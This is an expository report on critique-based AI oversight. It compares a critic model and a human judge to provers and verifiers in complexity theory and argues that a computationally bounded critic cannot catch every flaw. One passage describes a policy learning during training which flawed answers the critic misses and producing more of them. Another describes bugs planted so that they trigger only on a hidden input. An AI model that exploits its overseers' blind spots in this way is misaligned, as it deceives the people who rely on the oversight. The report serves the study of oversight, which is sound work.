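# Bounded AI critics and the all-powerful prover assumption in complexity analogies for AI oversight

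## What does the comparison with proof systems assume about the critic?

Critique-based oversight is a way to supervise AI systems whose answers are too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. One model, the policy, answers a question, and another, the critic, looks for a flaw in the answer and points to it. A human judge then only has to decide whether that flaw is real, which is usually much less work than reviewing the whole answer. For example, a programmer who would never have found a bug in ten thousand lines of code can often confirm it within minutes once someone points out the line.

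Researchers justify the method partly by comparing it with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or outside help needed to solve them. Complexity theorists study how a weak party, the verifier, can check the claims of a much stronger party, the prover. They have proved that the verifier can settle questions far too hard for it to solve alone if the prover supplies the right evidence. The judge corresponds to the verifier and the critic to the prover. But the prover in these theorems has unlimited computing power and always finds the evidence if it exists, while a trained critic has limited computing power and overlooks things.

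### Certificates, provers and verifiers

A problem is in the class P if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time verifier can confirm.

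The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's $n$ true-or-false variables makes the whole formula true. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the formula. But there are $2^n$ possible settings, about $10^{30}$ for a hundred variables, and no known method quickly finds one that works for every formula that has one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a formal definition of NP with an added black box for human judgment. Let $L$ be the set of inputs for which the right answer is "yes". Without the black box, $L$ is in NP if there is a polynomial-time machine $M$ such that $x \in L$ exactly when there exists a string $w$, of length polynomial in the length of $x$, with $M(x, w) = 1$. The string $w$ is called a certificate or witness.

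This definition requires a certificate only for "yes" answers. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has one. For example, deciding whether a formula has no satisfying setting is a co-NP problem. A single satisfying setting shows that the answer is "no", but nobody knows of a type of short certificate that would confirm every "yes".

In the 1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff generalised certificates to interactive proofs, in which the two parties exchange messages and the verifier may choose its questions at random. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) describes the set-up in the usual terms, with an "all-powerful prover" trying to convince a computationally bounded verifier. An interactive proof needs completeness, which means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim. It also needs soundness,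 which means that no prover, even a dishonest one, can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with small probability.

### The flaw relation

To apply this to critiques, write $V(q, a, c) = 1$ if the critique $c$ points out a real flaw in the answer $a$ to the question $q$ and the judge can confirm it with little effort, and $V(q, a, c) = 0$ otherwise. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models on essentially this relation, which they called "helpfulness". Given a question, an answer and a critique, the models predict whether the critique is valid and helpful. In one of their artificial tasks, the question is a satisfiable formula made up of short clauses, and the answer is a setting of its variables. A critique names a clause that the setting fails to satisfy, and the judge can confirm it by checking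 the few variables in that clause.

An answer has a checkable flaw if some critique passes the judge's test:

$$\text{Flawed}(q,a) \iff \exists c\; V(q,a,c) = 1.$$

This definition has the same form as the definition of NP, with the critique as the certificate. "This answer is flawed" is therefore an NP-type claim, and "this answer has no valid critique", or $\forall c\; V(q,a,c) = 0$, is a co-NP-type claim. Under this definition, a problem with the answer does not count as a flaw if no critique could convince the judge of it.

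*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier in classical theory is an algorithm that executes every check exactly. People make mistakes when they check, and those mistakes are a large subject of their own. To study the critic's failures in isolation, this report assumes from here on that the judge evaluates $V$ correctly for every critique that comes up.

A developer wants more than verdicts on single answers. The aim of training is a policy that gives good answers, which presupposes that there are some:

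$$\exists a\; \forall c\; V(q,a,c) = 0.$$

The claim "there is an answer such that every critique of it fails" has the form that defines a class called $\Sigma_2^P$, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Each level of the hierarchy adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". P is level 0, and NP and co-NP are level 1. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that each further level contains harder problems.

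### Training methods on the ladder

In Appendix B of their paper, Saunders and colleagues use this ladder to argue for critiques. They treat humans as polynomial-time machines and models as computationally unbounded, and ask which problems the humans can solve by interacting with the models. Their answer depends on what the humans have to do during training.

| Training method | What humans provide | What training rewards | Level |
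|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations of the task | Imitating the human | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | Evaluations of answers | Answers in which humans find no flaw | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Evaluations of critiques | Answers without a critique that humans judge valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Evaluations of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which humans find no flaw even with a critic's help | 2 |
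| Iterative refinement | Edits to answers | Answers that humans cannot improve | 0 |

Behavioural cloning stays at level 0 because people can only demonstrate what they can do themselves. Evaluating someone else's solution is easier than producing one, which gives level 1. Level 2 methods add a critic, and Saunders and colleagues observe that the standard hardest problem at that level in effect asks for an answer with no recognisable critique. On this view, critiques are the natural way to help a human evaluator. Adding a model that criticises the critiques would lead to level 3.

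The assumption about the critic enters at level 2. For recursive reward modelling, Saunders and colleagues reach that level by giving the verifier access to a model trained on human evaluations, which they treat as analogous to an NP/co-NP oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers any query in one step and is never wrong, so an NP oracle would always be correct about whether an answer has a valid critique. A model trained on human evaluations has learned to produce critiques that often succeed, but the definition of $\Sigma_2^P$ does not allow for an oracle that is sometimes wrong.

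Saunders and colleagues are more careful outside the appendix. In describing their tasks, they say only that they hope to be able to generate a concrete critique whenever an answer deserves one. Even in the appendix, they remark that iterative refinement, which the analogy places at the bottom, could be very powerful if the model's computation, rather than the human's, is the limiting factor. A bounded critic's computation is a limiting factor, so the levels in the table describe what the human side of each method permits, and a given model may not reach them.

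### Debate and PSPACE

Saunders and colleagues took the analogy from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training two models to argue with each other in front of a human judge. To get a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and allow the models arbitrary computational power. If $H$ answers the question alone, the method solves problems in P. If a model proposes $x$ and $H$ checks it, the method solves problems of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, the class NP. If an opponent can reply with $y$, it solves problems of the form $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, the class $\Sigma_2^P$. Each additional turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

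Debate can solve any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By a textbook result, any PSPACE problem can be written as a long alternating formula $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \ldots H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots)$, where $H$ can be computed in polynomial time. A debate turns this formula into a game in which the debater defending "yes" chooses the values after each $\exists$ and the opponent chooses the values after each $\forall$. The defender has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, so if both sides play perfectly, the winner gives the right answer.

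Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes shows how much the debaters may have to compute. Alice says how many primes there are below some $n$-bit number $N$, and how many of those are below $N/2$. If her total is wrong, her figure for the lower half or her implied figure for the upper half must also be wrong. Bob names the half with the error, Alice splits it again, and they repeat this for about $n$ rounds until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some additions and this one easy test. Bob, however, has to know in every round which half contains the error, and the natural way to find out is to count the primes. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for this takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which for 200-bit numbers is about $2^{100}$, far beyond any computer. If Bob guesses instead and picks the wrong half, Alice can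 give true figures from then on, and her false total goes undetected.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, the only limits can be the models' capacity and the developers' ability to train them, not human supervision. They also concede that no practical system can play optimally, so what matters is how debaters play near the optimum. They hope that debaters there may sometimes miss arguments but will not intend to mislead, though they say this hope is far from a solid argument. They add that debate relies on opponents of roughly matched strength, since a debater who is too strong may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. They list theoretical models with more realistic agents as a topic for future work.

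### Existing and being found

In the definition of NP, "a proof exists" means only that the verifier would accept some string of the permitted length. Nobody needs to have that string, but oversight works only if somebody does. Suppose the policy wrongly answers that a certain formula has no satisfying setting. A satisfying setting would be a valid critique, and the judge could check it in one pass, but the judge has nothing to check until the critic finds one.

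Irving and colleagues write the NP case as $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which means only that a witness $x$ exists, but they describe $x$ as a witness that the model has found. This is harmless for a model with unlimited computing power, because exhaustive search finds any witness that exists. Cryptographers distinguish the two because they need provers that run on actual machines. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) defines an efficient prover for an NP problem as a polynomial-time machine that receives the witness as an extra input. Such a prover can convince a verifier, but nobody expects it to find the witness. A critic receives only a question and an answer, so it has to find any witness itself.

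Limiting the prover does not affect soundness, because the original definition, as restated in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021), covers runs of the protocol with any prover $P^*$, including a weak one. Assuming a weak prover can even help. Cryptographers call a protocol an "interactive argument" if its soundness only has to hold against polynomial-time provers, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, obtain more efficient checks on AI systems this way than when they also guard against unbounded cheats. For critiques, soundness means that no critic, strong or weak, can get a correct judge to reject an answer that has no checkable flaw, so false alarms only take up the judge's time.

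Completeness is different because it concerns only the correct prover, so the guarantee no longer holds if a weaker prover takes its place. Some protocols have a small completeness error even in theory, but this error doesn't account for a weaker prover. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes a protocol with a completeness error below $10^{-10}$, which is the chance that the verifier's coin tosses lead it to reject an honest proof. That figure does not include the chance that the prover fails to find the proof.

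### How a missed flaw becomes an accepted answer

Let $C(q,a)$ be the critique that the critic produces, and let

$$r(q,a) = \Pr[V(q,a,C(q,a)) = 1]$$

be the probability, over the critic's own randomness, that the critique is valid. The judge rejects the answer if the critique is valid and accepts it otherwise. Saunders and colleagues describe the same rule for a simple two-step debate: the human counts an answer as good if and only if the critique is not helpful. For an answer without a checkable flaw, $r(q,a) = 0$ whatever the critic does. For a flawed answer, an all-powerful prover would have $r(q,a) = 1$. A bounded critic has some lower value on at least some answers, and the process then accepts the flawed answer with probability $1 - r(q,a)$.

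If the prover in an ordinary proof system fails to prove a true claim, the verifier does not accept the claim, which is the safer kind of error. The critic, however, tries to show that an answer is flawed, while the people who rely on the process want to know that it is good. If the critic fails to show a real flaw, they may accept a bad answer, and if it convinces them of a flaw that isn't there, they may reject a good one.

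| Event | For the claim "this answer is flawed" | For the claim "this answer is good" |
|---|---|---|
| The critic misses a real flaw | Completeness error: a true claim goes unproved | Soundness error: a flawed answer gets through |
| The judge believes in a flaw that is not there | Soundness error: a false claim passes | Completeness error: a good answer fails |

If the judge is always correct, the only remaining errors are flawed answers that get through because the critic fails to produce a valid critique. A critic with a recall of 90 per cent produces a valid critique for nine in ten flawed answers, so one in ten gets through.

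Definition 4.1 in Brown-Cohen and colleagues describes a debate between $A$, who argues that the answer is "yes", and $B$, who disputes this, before a verifier $V$. Completeness requires that when the right answer is "yes", the honest $A$ gets the verifier to accept with probability at least $c$, which is above one half, against every possible opponent $B'$. Soundness requires that when the right answer is "no", the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$, which is below one half, for every possible $A'$, *provided that the honest $B$ is the opponent*. The classical definition of soundness involves no honest prover, whereas this one relies on an honest prover as the critic. If $B$ is replaced with a model that overlooks a step, the bound $s$ no longer applies.

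Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this definition partly because earlier theory had assumed unbounded provers. Under their definition, honest debaters must succeed within a stated time limit, even against opponents with no limit. This reduces what the theory demands of $B$ but does not remove the demand. In their account of how people would use a trained system, the user trusts $A$'s output as long as $B$ does not point out a flaw. The user therefore trusts the output both when it has no flaws and when $B$ fails to find one.

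*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) assigns the same roles to two debaters: Alice defends her work, and Bob looks for flaws in it. If Alice's claim is correct, she can always win, whatever Bob does. If it is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the protocol honestly, so the judge relies entirely on Bob for protection against false claims.

### Every flaw, or most flaws?

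Completeness can be a promise about each instance or a promise about an average. For a critic, completeness on every instance means that

$$r(q,a) \geq 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } (q,a) \text{ with a checkable flaw.}$$

Completeness on average over a distribution $D$ of flawed answers requires only that the mean of $r(q,a)$ over $D$ be at least $1 - \delta$. Experimenters estimate this mean when they measure recall on a test set.

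Theorists also use the average-case requirement. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) defines a type of proof system in which soundness must hold for every input, but completeness only has to hold for a random one. In its example, a prover tries to show that random logical formulas have no satisfying assignment. The verifier must accept a false proof with probability at most one third for every satisfiable formula, but it only needs to accept two thirds of the time over a random formula and its own coin tosses. Similarly, a correct judge rejects a trained critic's false alarms on every answer, while the critic only finds flaws on average.

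The value of such an average guarantee depends on which claim the model has to prove. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum on "self-proving models", which prove to a verifier that their own answers are correct, with ordinary soundness and a relaxed, distributional form of completeness. If such a model cannot prove a correct answer, the user gets no answer, but if a critic cannot prove that an answer is wrong, the user gets a wrong answer that the process has approved. Relaxing completeness therefore makes a self-proving model less useful, whereas it makes oversight by a critic less safe. In debate, the averaging accordingly applies to soundness. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, is sound only on average over its inputs, which is enough to make trained debaters honest on all but a small fraction of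 questions. Their own protocol, for the same class of problems, gives the guarantee on each individual question.

Average recall also doesn't show whether a critic misses flaws at random or always misses the same ones. Suppose two critics each have an average recall of 90 per cent, so that a single run over a test set can't be used to distinguish them. The first finds any given flaw with probability 0.9 on each independent attempt, so its chance of missing a flaw five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. The second always finds the same nine-tenths of the flaws and never finds the rest, so it still misses one in ten however many attempts it makes.

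Finally, the average is over $D$, and the policy produces the answers in $D$. If the policy learns during training which flawed answers the critic misses, it will produce more of them. The critic's recall on the policy's new answers can then fall even though its performance on the old test set is unchanged. A guarantee on every instance would hold for any answer the policy produced.

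## Could a computationally bounded critic find every flaw that exists?

A computationally bounded critic almost certainly could not find every flaw. A polynomial-time critic that found every checkable flaw could also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. P would then equal NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. The proof turns a logical formula into a short program that has a bug exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

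### From satisfiability to bug-finding

Take any formula $\varphi$ with $n$ true-or-false variables.

1. Write a program that reads $n$ bits, evaluates $\varphi$ on them, and returns 1 if $\varphi$ comes out true and 0 otherwise. The program is about as long as the formula, and a computer can write it in one pass.
2. Let the question $q$ be whether this program ever returns 1, and let the policy's answer $a$ be "never".
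3. A critique $c$ is an input to the program. The judge runs the program on $c$, and $V(q,a,c) = 1$ exactly when it returns 1. One run takes polynomial time, so any flaw here is checkable.
4. The answer is therefore flawed exactly when some setting of the variables makes $\varphi$ true.
5. Now suppose that a critic $C$ runs in polynomial time and produces a valid critique whenever one exists. Run $C$ on $(q,a)$, then run the program on the input that $C$ reports. If the program returns 1, $\varphi$ is satisfiable. If it returns 0, $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, because otherwise $C$ would have reported an input that works.

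Every step takes polynomial time, so together they decide satisfiability in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that any NP problem can be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time, so P = NP.

With 60 variables, the program has $2^{60}$ possible inputs, about $10^{18}$. A computer that tests a billion inputs per second would need more than 36 years to try them all, and each further variable doubles the time. Checking an input that somebody else has found takes one run. Good satisfiability solvers do far better than trying every input, and they can solve many, but not all, formulas with thousands of variables.

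The proof only requires the critic to find an input that makes a program misbehave whenever one exists, so it applies even to a critic that only reviews code. The converse also holds. If P = NP, then for every kind of checkable flaw, there is a polynomial-time critic that finds a flaw whenever one exists, because a fast method for deciding whether a flaw exists also yields a fast method for finding it. But the analogy also treats the judge as a polynomial-time machine, so in that case the judge could find the flaw without a critic.

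Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so the result is conditional. According to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), the question was still open in late November 2026, and even a proof that P = NP might not supply a method fast enough to use. For example, an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps counts as polynomial, but for 60 variables it is far slower than trying all $2^{60}$ inputs.

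### Random sampling and trained networks

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a critic may miss a flaw on one attempt and find it on the next. This does not rescue completeness. Suppose that for some fixed $k$ a critic finds a flaw with probability at least $1/n^k$ in every flawed answer of size $n$, and let it try $n^{k+1}$ times. The probability that every attempt fails is at most

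$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^k}\right)^{n^{k+1}} \leq e^{-n}.$$

The judge rejects all false alarms, so the only possible error is to overlook a satisfiable formula, and the probability of that is tiny. RP is the class of problems with such algorithms, and NP = RP would surprise theorists about as much as P = NP. If NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time critic can find each checkable flaw with probability 0.9 per attempt, as the critic imagined earlier does, or even with probability one in a million. Every polynomial-time critic faces some flawed answers on which its chance of success is too small for any polynomial number of attempts to make up for.

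Trained networks need a separate argument, because the proof so far assumes one fixed algorithm for inputs of every length. A network has billions of weights, and training may have stored information in them that no short algorithm could compute quickly. Complexity theorists model this with circuits. A network with fixed weights and a fixed limit on how much text it reads and writes performs a bounded number of arithmetic operations, so it amounts to a circuit of fixed size. For longer inputs, developers would train a larger network. The class P/poly contains the problems that can be solved by a family of circuits, one for each input length, whose size grows only polynomially with that length. The definition ignores how long it takes to find the circuits, so it effectively allows unlimited training.

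If some family of networks of polynomial size found every checkable flaw, NP would lie inside P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published a theorem in 1980 about what would follow: the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The lecture notes *Karp-Lipton Theorem* reduce the proof to rewriting statements of the form "for every $y$ there is a $z$" so that "there is" comes first. With a complete critic, the rewriting takes one line. Consider the claim that every answer to $q$ has a valid critique:

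$$\forall a\; \exists c\; V(q,a,c) = 1 \quad\iff\quad \exists C\; \forall a\; V(q,a,C(q,a)) = 1.$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits of some fixed polynomial size. If the right-hand side is true, $C$ supplies a critique for every answer, so the left-hand side is true. If the left-hand side is true, the complete critic is a suitable $C$. The same step removes an alternation at every higher level, so every level above 2 collapses to level 2. On the ladder that Saunders and colleagues use to compare training methods, a model that criticises critiques would then add nothing in principle beyond a plain critic. Most theorists expect the levels to be distinct, so they also expect that no such family of networks exists, regardless of training.

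Much the same limit applies when the judge questions the critic at length instead of receiving a single critique. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* shows that a verifier that communicates only with provers in P/poly can accept only problems that are "low" for the second level of the hierarchy. A problem is low for a level if getting answers to it on demand would not let that level solve anything new. If satisfiability were low for the second level, the hierarchy would collapse there too.

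### What the argument leaves open

These results show that a bounded critic misses some flaws in some sufficiently long answers, but they don't establish how long those answers must be or how many flaws the critic misses.

Hardness claims such as P ≠ NP are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. P ≠ NP alone therefore does not rule out a critic that finds every flaw in every program a company will ever write. Theorists also work with a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes at least about $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Even this conjecture does not specify the value of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the bound for 60 variables would be 64 steps, which is no obstacle, while the bound for 1,000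 variables would be $2^{100}$.

Many flaws are also easy to find. In the satisfiability task of Saunders and colleagues, the difficulty of the search depends on what the policy claims about the formula. If the policy proposes a setting of the variables, the critic can find an unsatisfied clause by reading through the clauses once. If the policy claims that no setting works, the critic has to search among $2^n$ settings. In their addition task, the models add two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and its correct value. There are at most 70 possible critiques, so a critic could apply the judge's test to each one, or just redo the sum. In general, a polynomial-time critic can be complete whenever the number of possible critiques grows only polynomially.

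A hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. Saunders and colleagues suggest that computing a fingerprint might be no harder than recognising a correct one, while finding a file with a given fingerprint might be much harder than checking one. A critic can refute a false claim about a file's fingerprint by recomputing it. To refute the claim that no file has a certain fingerprint, the critic would have to produce such a file, and designers of hash functions try to make that infeasible.

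The results also concern the worst case. A critic that misses only one flaw in a billion is still incomplete in the sense of the proof. Oversight depends on the distribution $D$ of flawed answers that a real policy produces, and most ordinary bugs don't resemble hard satisfiability problems. A programmer forgets that a list may be empty, or counts from one instead of zero, and the program fails on a large share of its inputs. If it fails on 1 per cent of them, 500 random tests have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing the bug. But if a program with 60 input bits fails on only one input, a billion random tests have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. A critic that reads the code may do much better than random testing here, but only if the code contains some clue to the bad input.

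Theorists don't know whether P ≠ NP implies that any NP problem is hard on average, so the worst-case theorem can't show that a critic will do badly on $D$. Cryptographers have to assume average-case hardness separately. They need it because a hash function is of little use if an attacker can invert it on most values. If their assumption is right, some distributions of flaws defeat a bounded critic nearly every time. For example, a program might misbehave only on the input whose hash equals a value stored in the code. The critic can see the stored value and the test but can't work out the input, although whoever planted the bug may know it. Complexity theory can't show whether a trained policy produces many flaws of this kind, so that has to be tested empirically.

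### How powerful does the honest prover have to be?

The definition of an interactive proof puts no limit on the prover's computational power. Arora and Barak (2007) note in *Computational Complexity* that the prover may even compute functions that no algorithm can. The provers in the classical theorems need far less power, and how much they need depends on the class of problems.

For problems in NP, the honest prover only has to find a witness. A critic looking for one bad input among $2^{60}$ has the same kind of task.

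For co-NP, the known proofs ask for more. Suppose the policy's claim is true and the program never returns 1. The policy can prove this to the judge directly, without a critic, through the sum-check protocol. Both parties first turn the formula into a polynomial by replacing "not $x$" with $1 - X$ and "$x$ and $y$" with $XY$. The clause "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$" becomes $1 - (1-X)(1-Y)Z$. The product $P$ of all these clause polynomials is 1 for every satisfying setting and 0 for every other setting, so the number of satisfying settings is

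$$K = \sum_{b_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{b_n \in \{0,1\}} P(b_1, \ldots, b_n).$$

The prover claims that $K = 0$. All arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ larger than $2^n$. In the first round, the prover leaves the first variable open, sums over all the others and sends the resulting one-variable polynomial, $h(X_1)$. The verifier checks that $h(0) + h(1) = K$, picks a random number $r_1$ and asks the prover to justify the value $h(r_1)$ in the same way, now with the second variable open. After $n$ rounds, every variable has a value, and the verifier evaluates $P$ at that point without the prover's help.

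A prover who starts from a false $K$ must send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the false polynomial and the true one have different values at the random number unless it is one of those points. The chance that a false claim survives all the rounds is at most about $dn/p$. For a formula with 60 variables and 250 three-variable clauses, $d$ is at most 750, and the chance is below 1 in $10^{13}$.

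The verifier does little work, but the honest prover's first message alone requires sums over $2^{59}$ settings of the other variables. In effect, the prover has to count satisfying settings, even though the claim is only that none exist. Counting them appears to be much harder than deciding whether there are any. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time machine that could get such counts in a single step would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Arora and Barak call it curious that the prover in many known interactive proofs has to do more than decide the question. Their 2007 draft lists as an open problem whether a weaker prover could suffice here.

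In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that bears on the difficulty of counting. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, which is as hard to evaluate in general as the number of satisfying settings of a formula. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by Anthropic's result, a circuit of additions and multiplications needs size at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ to compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ table. That is more than polynomial, but far less than the roughly $2^n$ of the best known method. A prover on an ordinary computer can do more than add and multiply, so the result doesn't settle how fast it could count. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that VP ≠ VNP does not by itself prove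 P ≠ NP. Three separate programs had checked Anthropic's proof, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

A prover needs only polynomial memory for PSPACE, the largest class that interactive proofs reach. Arora and Barak note that for any given verifier, an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the best possible prover's messages. It may need exponential time, because it works through the possible continuations one at a time, reusing the same memory. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, explains that theorists can't expect a weaker prover to suffice for the whole class, because anyone able to run the best prover could run the verifier against it and so decide the problem. An all-powerful prover therefore has no advantage over one with polynomial memory and exponential time, but no AI model has exponential time.

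Arora and Barak also prove that if polynomial-size circuits could solve every PSPACE problem, all of PSPACE would be in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, an even more drastic collapse than the one in the Karp–Lipton theorem. Such a circuit could compute this prover's answers, so the prover could send it to the verifier in a single message, and the verifier could run the whole protocol against it without further help. The verifier would not have to trust the circuit, because soundness holds against every prover.

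## If a model can tell that an answer is flawed, can it show the flaw?

A critic sometimes fails to point out a flaw in an answer that the same model would call flawed if asked only for a verdict. A model trained to give such verdicts is called a discriminator. A judge who acts only on valid critiques cannot use a discriminator's verdict, so the judge still accepts a flawed answer when the model detects the flaw but cannot show it.

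Complexity theorists distinguish decision problems, where the task is to determine whether a certificate exists, from search problems, where the task is to find one. For satisfiability, anyone who can solve the decision problem can also solve the search problem with modest extra work. This is probably false for some other problems in NP.

### Finding a certificate with yes-or-no questions

Suppose the policy claims that no setting of $x$, $y$ and $z$ makes this formula true:

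$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z).$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". A perfect decider for satisfiability detects that the policy is wrong, but it doesn't supply a setting of the variables that shows the flaw. The critic can find one by fixing the variables one at a time and running the decider again after each.

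| Question to the decider | What remains of the formula | Verdict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | All four clauses | Yes | The policy's claim is false |
| Is it satisfiable with $x$ true? | $z \land \lnot z \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$ | No | $x$ must be false |
| With $x$ false and $y$ true? | $\lnot z$ | Yes | $y$ can be true |
| With $x$ false, $y$ true and $z$ true? | A clause that is false | No | $z$ must be false |

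The critic reports "$x$ false, $y$ true, $z$ false", and the judge confirms it in one pass. A formula with $n$ variables takes $n + 1$ questions. Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) point out in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* that a reduction of this kind exists for every NP-complete problem (the hardest problems in NP), whatever type of certificate the judge asks for.

The extra questions take time, even for satisfiability. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar studied quasi-linear time, which is only slightly more than the time needed to read the input. They proved that if search reduced to decision for satisfiability within that limit, all of NP would be solvable in quasi-polynomial time, far less than researchers expect NP to need. Showing a flaw therefore probably takes noticeably more work than detecting it, though for satisfiability the difference is only polynomial.

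A trained discriminator also makes mistakes, and the method queries it on questions that may not have appeared in its training data. If it has a 99 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its chance of answering 100 in a row correctly is only about 37 per cent. The judge's final check would reveal a wrong setting but wouldn't correct it.

We can try the same idea on ordinary text. If a discriminator can detect whether the first $k$ lines of a proof contain a mistake, a critic can find the first bad line of a thousand-line proof in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. This requires that the discriminator be reliable on unfinished proofs and that the mistake be in a particular line. It would not help with a summary that leaves out something important.

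### Problems for which verdicts may not be enough

Bellare and Goldwasser proved that if EE ≠ NEE, there is a problem in NP for which search does not reduce to decision in polynomial time. EE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in $2^{c2^n}$ steps for some constant $c$, and NEE is the class in which a verifier can check certificates for "yes" answers within that time. The assumption that EE ≠ NEE is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for a much longer time limit. It implies P ≠ NP, but Bellare and Goldwasser left open whether P ≠ NP alone would be enough.

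One way to prove the theorem uses a problem with extremely few inputs. The proof starts with a problem that is in NEE but not in EE, and pads each input until it is so long that $2^{c2^n}$ steps for the original are only polynomially many for the padded version. The padded problem is in NP. Up to length $m$, it has only about $\log m$ inputs that could have the answer "yes", so a decider's answers to all of them amount to about $\log m$ bits, which have only polynomially many combinations. If those answers were enough to find a certificate, a critic could do without the decider, try every combination and check whether any of them led to a valid certificate. That would solve the padded problem in polynomial time and put the original in EE, contrary to the assumption, so the decider's answers must carry too little information for the critic to find a certificate.

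The theorem covers every type of certificate for the problem, so the judge cannot avoid it by accepting a different type. A conversation with the prover does not always help either. Bellare and Goldwasser also considered provers that run in polynomial time and can ask for verdicts on the problem. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, which allows for randomised algorithms, some problems in NP have no interactive proof that such a prover could carry out.

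For other problems, a conversation does let a prover show something that it can only detect. A number $x$ is a square modulo $N$ if it has the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by $N$. Suppose a critic can recognise such squares but can't find their roots, and wants to show that $x$ is not one. (All the numbers here share no factor with $N$.) The judge secretly tosses a coin, picks a random number $r$, and sends the critic either $r^2$ or $xr^2$, reduced modulo $N$. If $x$ is not a square, then $r^2$ is a square and $xr^2$ is not, so the critic can tell which one it received. If $x$ is a square, both messages are random squares and the critic can only guess. The probability of guessing correctly in 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million.

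In this protocol, the critic never points to anything, but the judge still gets good evidence. The protocol works because the judge can turn the disputed claim into fresh test cases whose answers only the judge knows in advance. There is no general way to do this for a disputed summary or program. Even within arithmetic, Bellare and Goldwasser knew of no comparable protocol for showing that $x$ *is* a square. All the known proofs required the prover to be able to factor $N$.

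*Search versus Decision for S2P* (Fortnow, 2025) studies a class of problems that resembles a one-round debate, in which whichever side is right has a statement that defeats every statement the other side could make. It compares deciding which side is right with finding that winning statement. Earlier work had shown that a randomised polynomial-time machine with an NP oracle can decide who is right. Fortnow shows that finding the winning statement is at least as hard as any search problem in which a solution is guaranteed to exist and a machine with an NP oracle can check it. If being able to decide who is right were enough to find the winning statement, the randomised machine could also solve an apparently larger class of problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

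### A flaw with two kinds of certificate

Suppose the policy claims that 91 is prime. By Fermat's little theorem, if $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. For 91 and $a = 2$, start from $2^{12} = 4096 = 45 \times 91 + 1$, which leaves remainder 1. Then

$$2^{90} = (2^{12})^7 \times 2^6 \equiv 1 \times 64 = 64 \pmod{91}.$$

The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation proves the policy wrong without revealing that $91 = 7 \times 13$.

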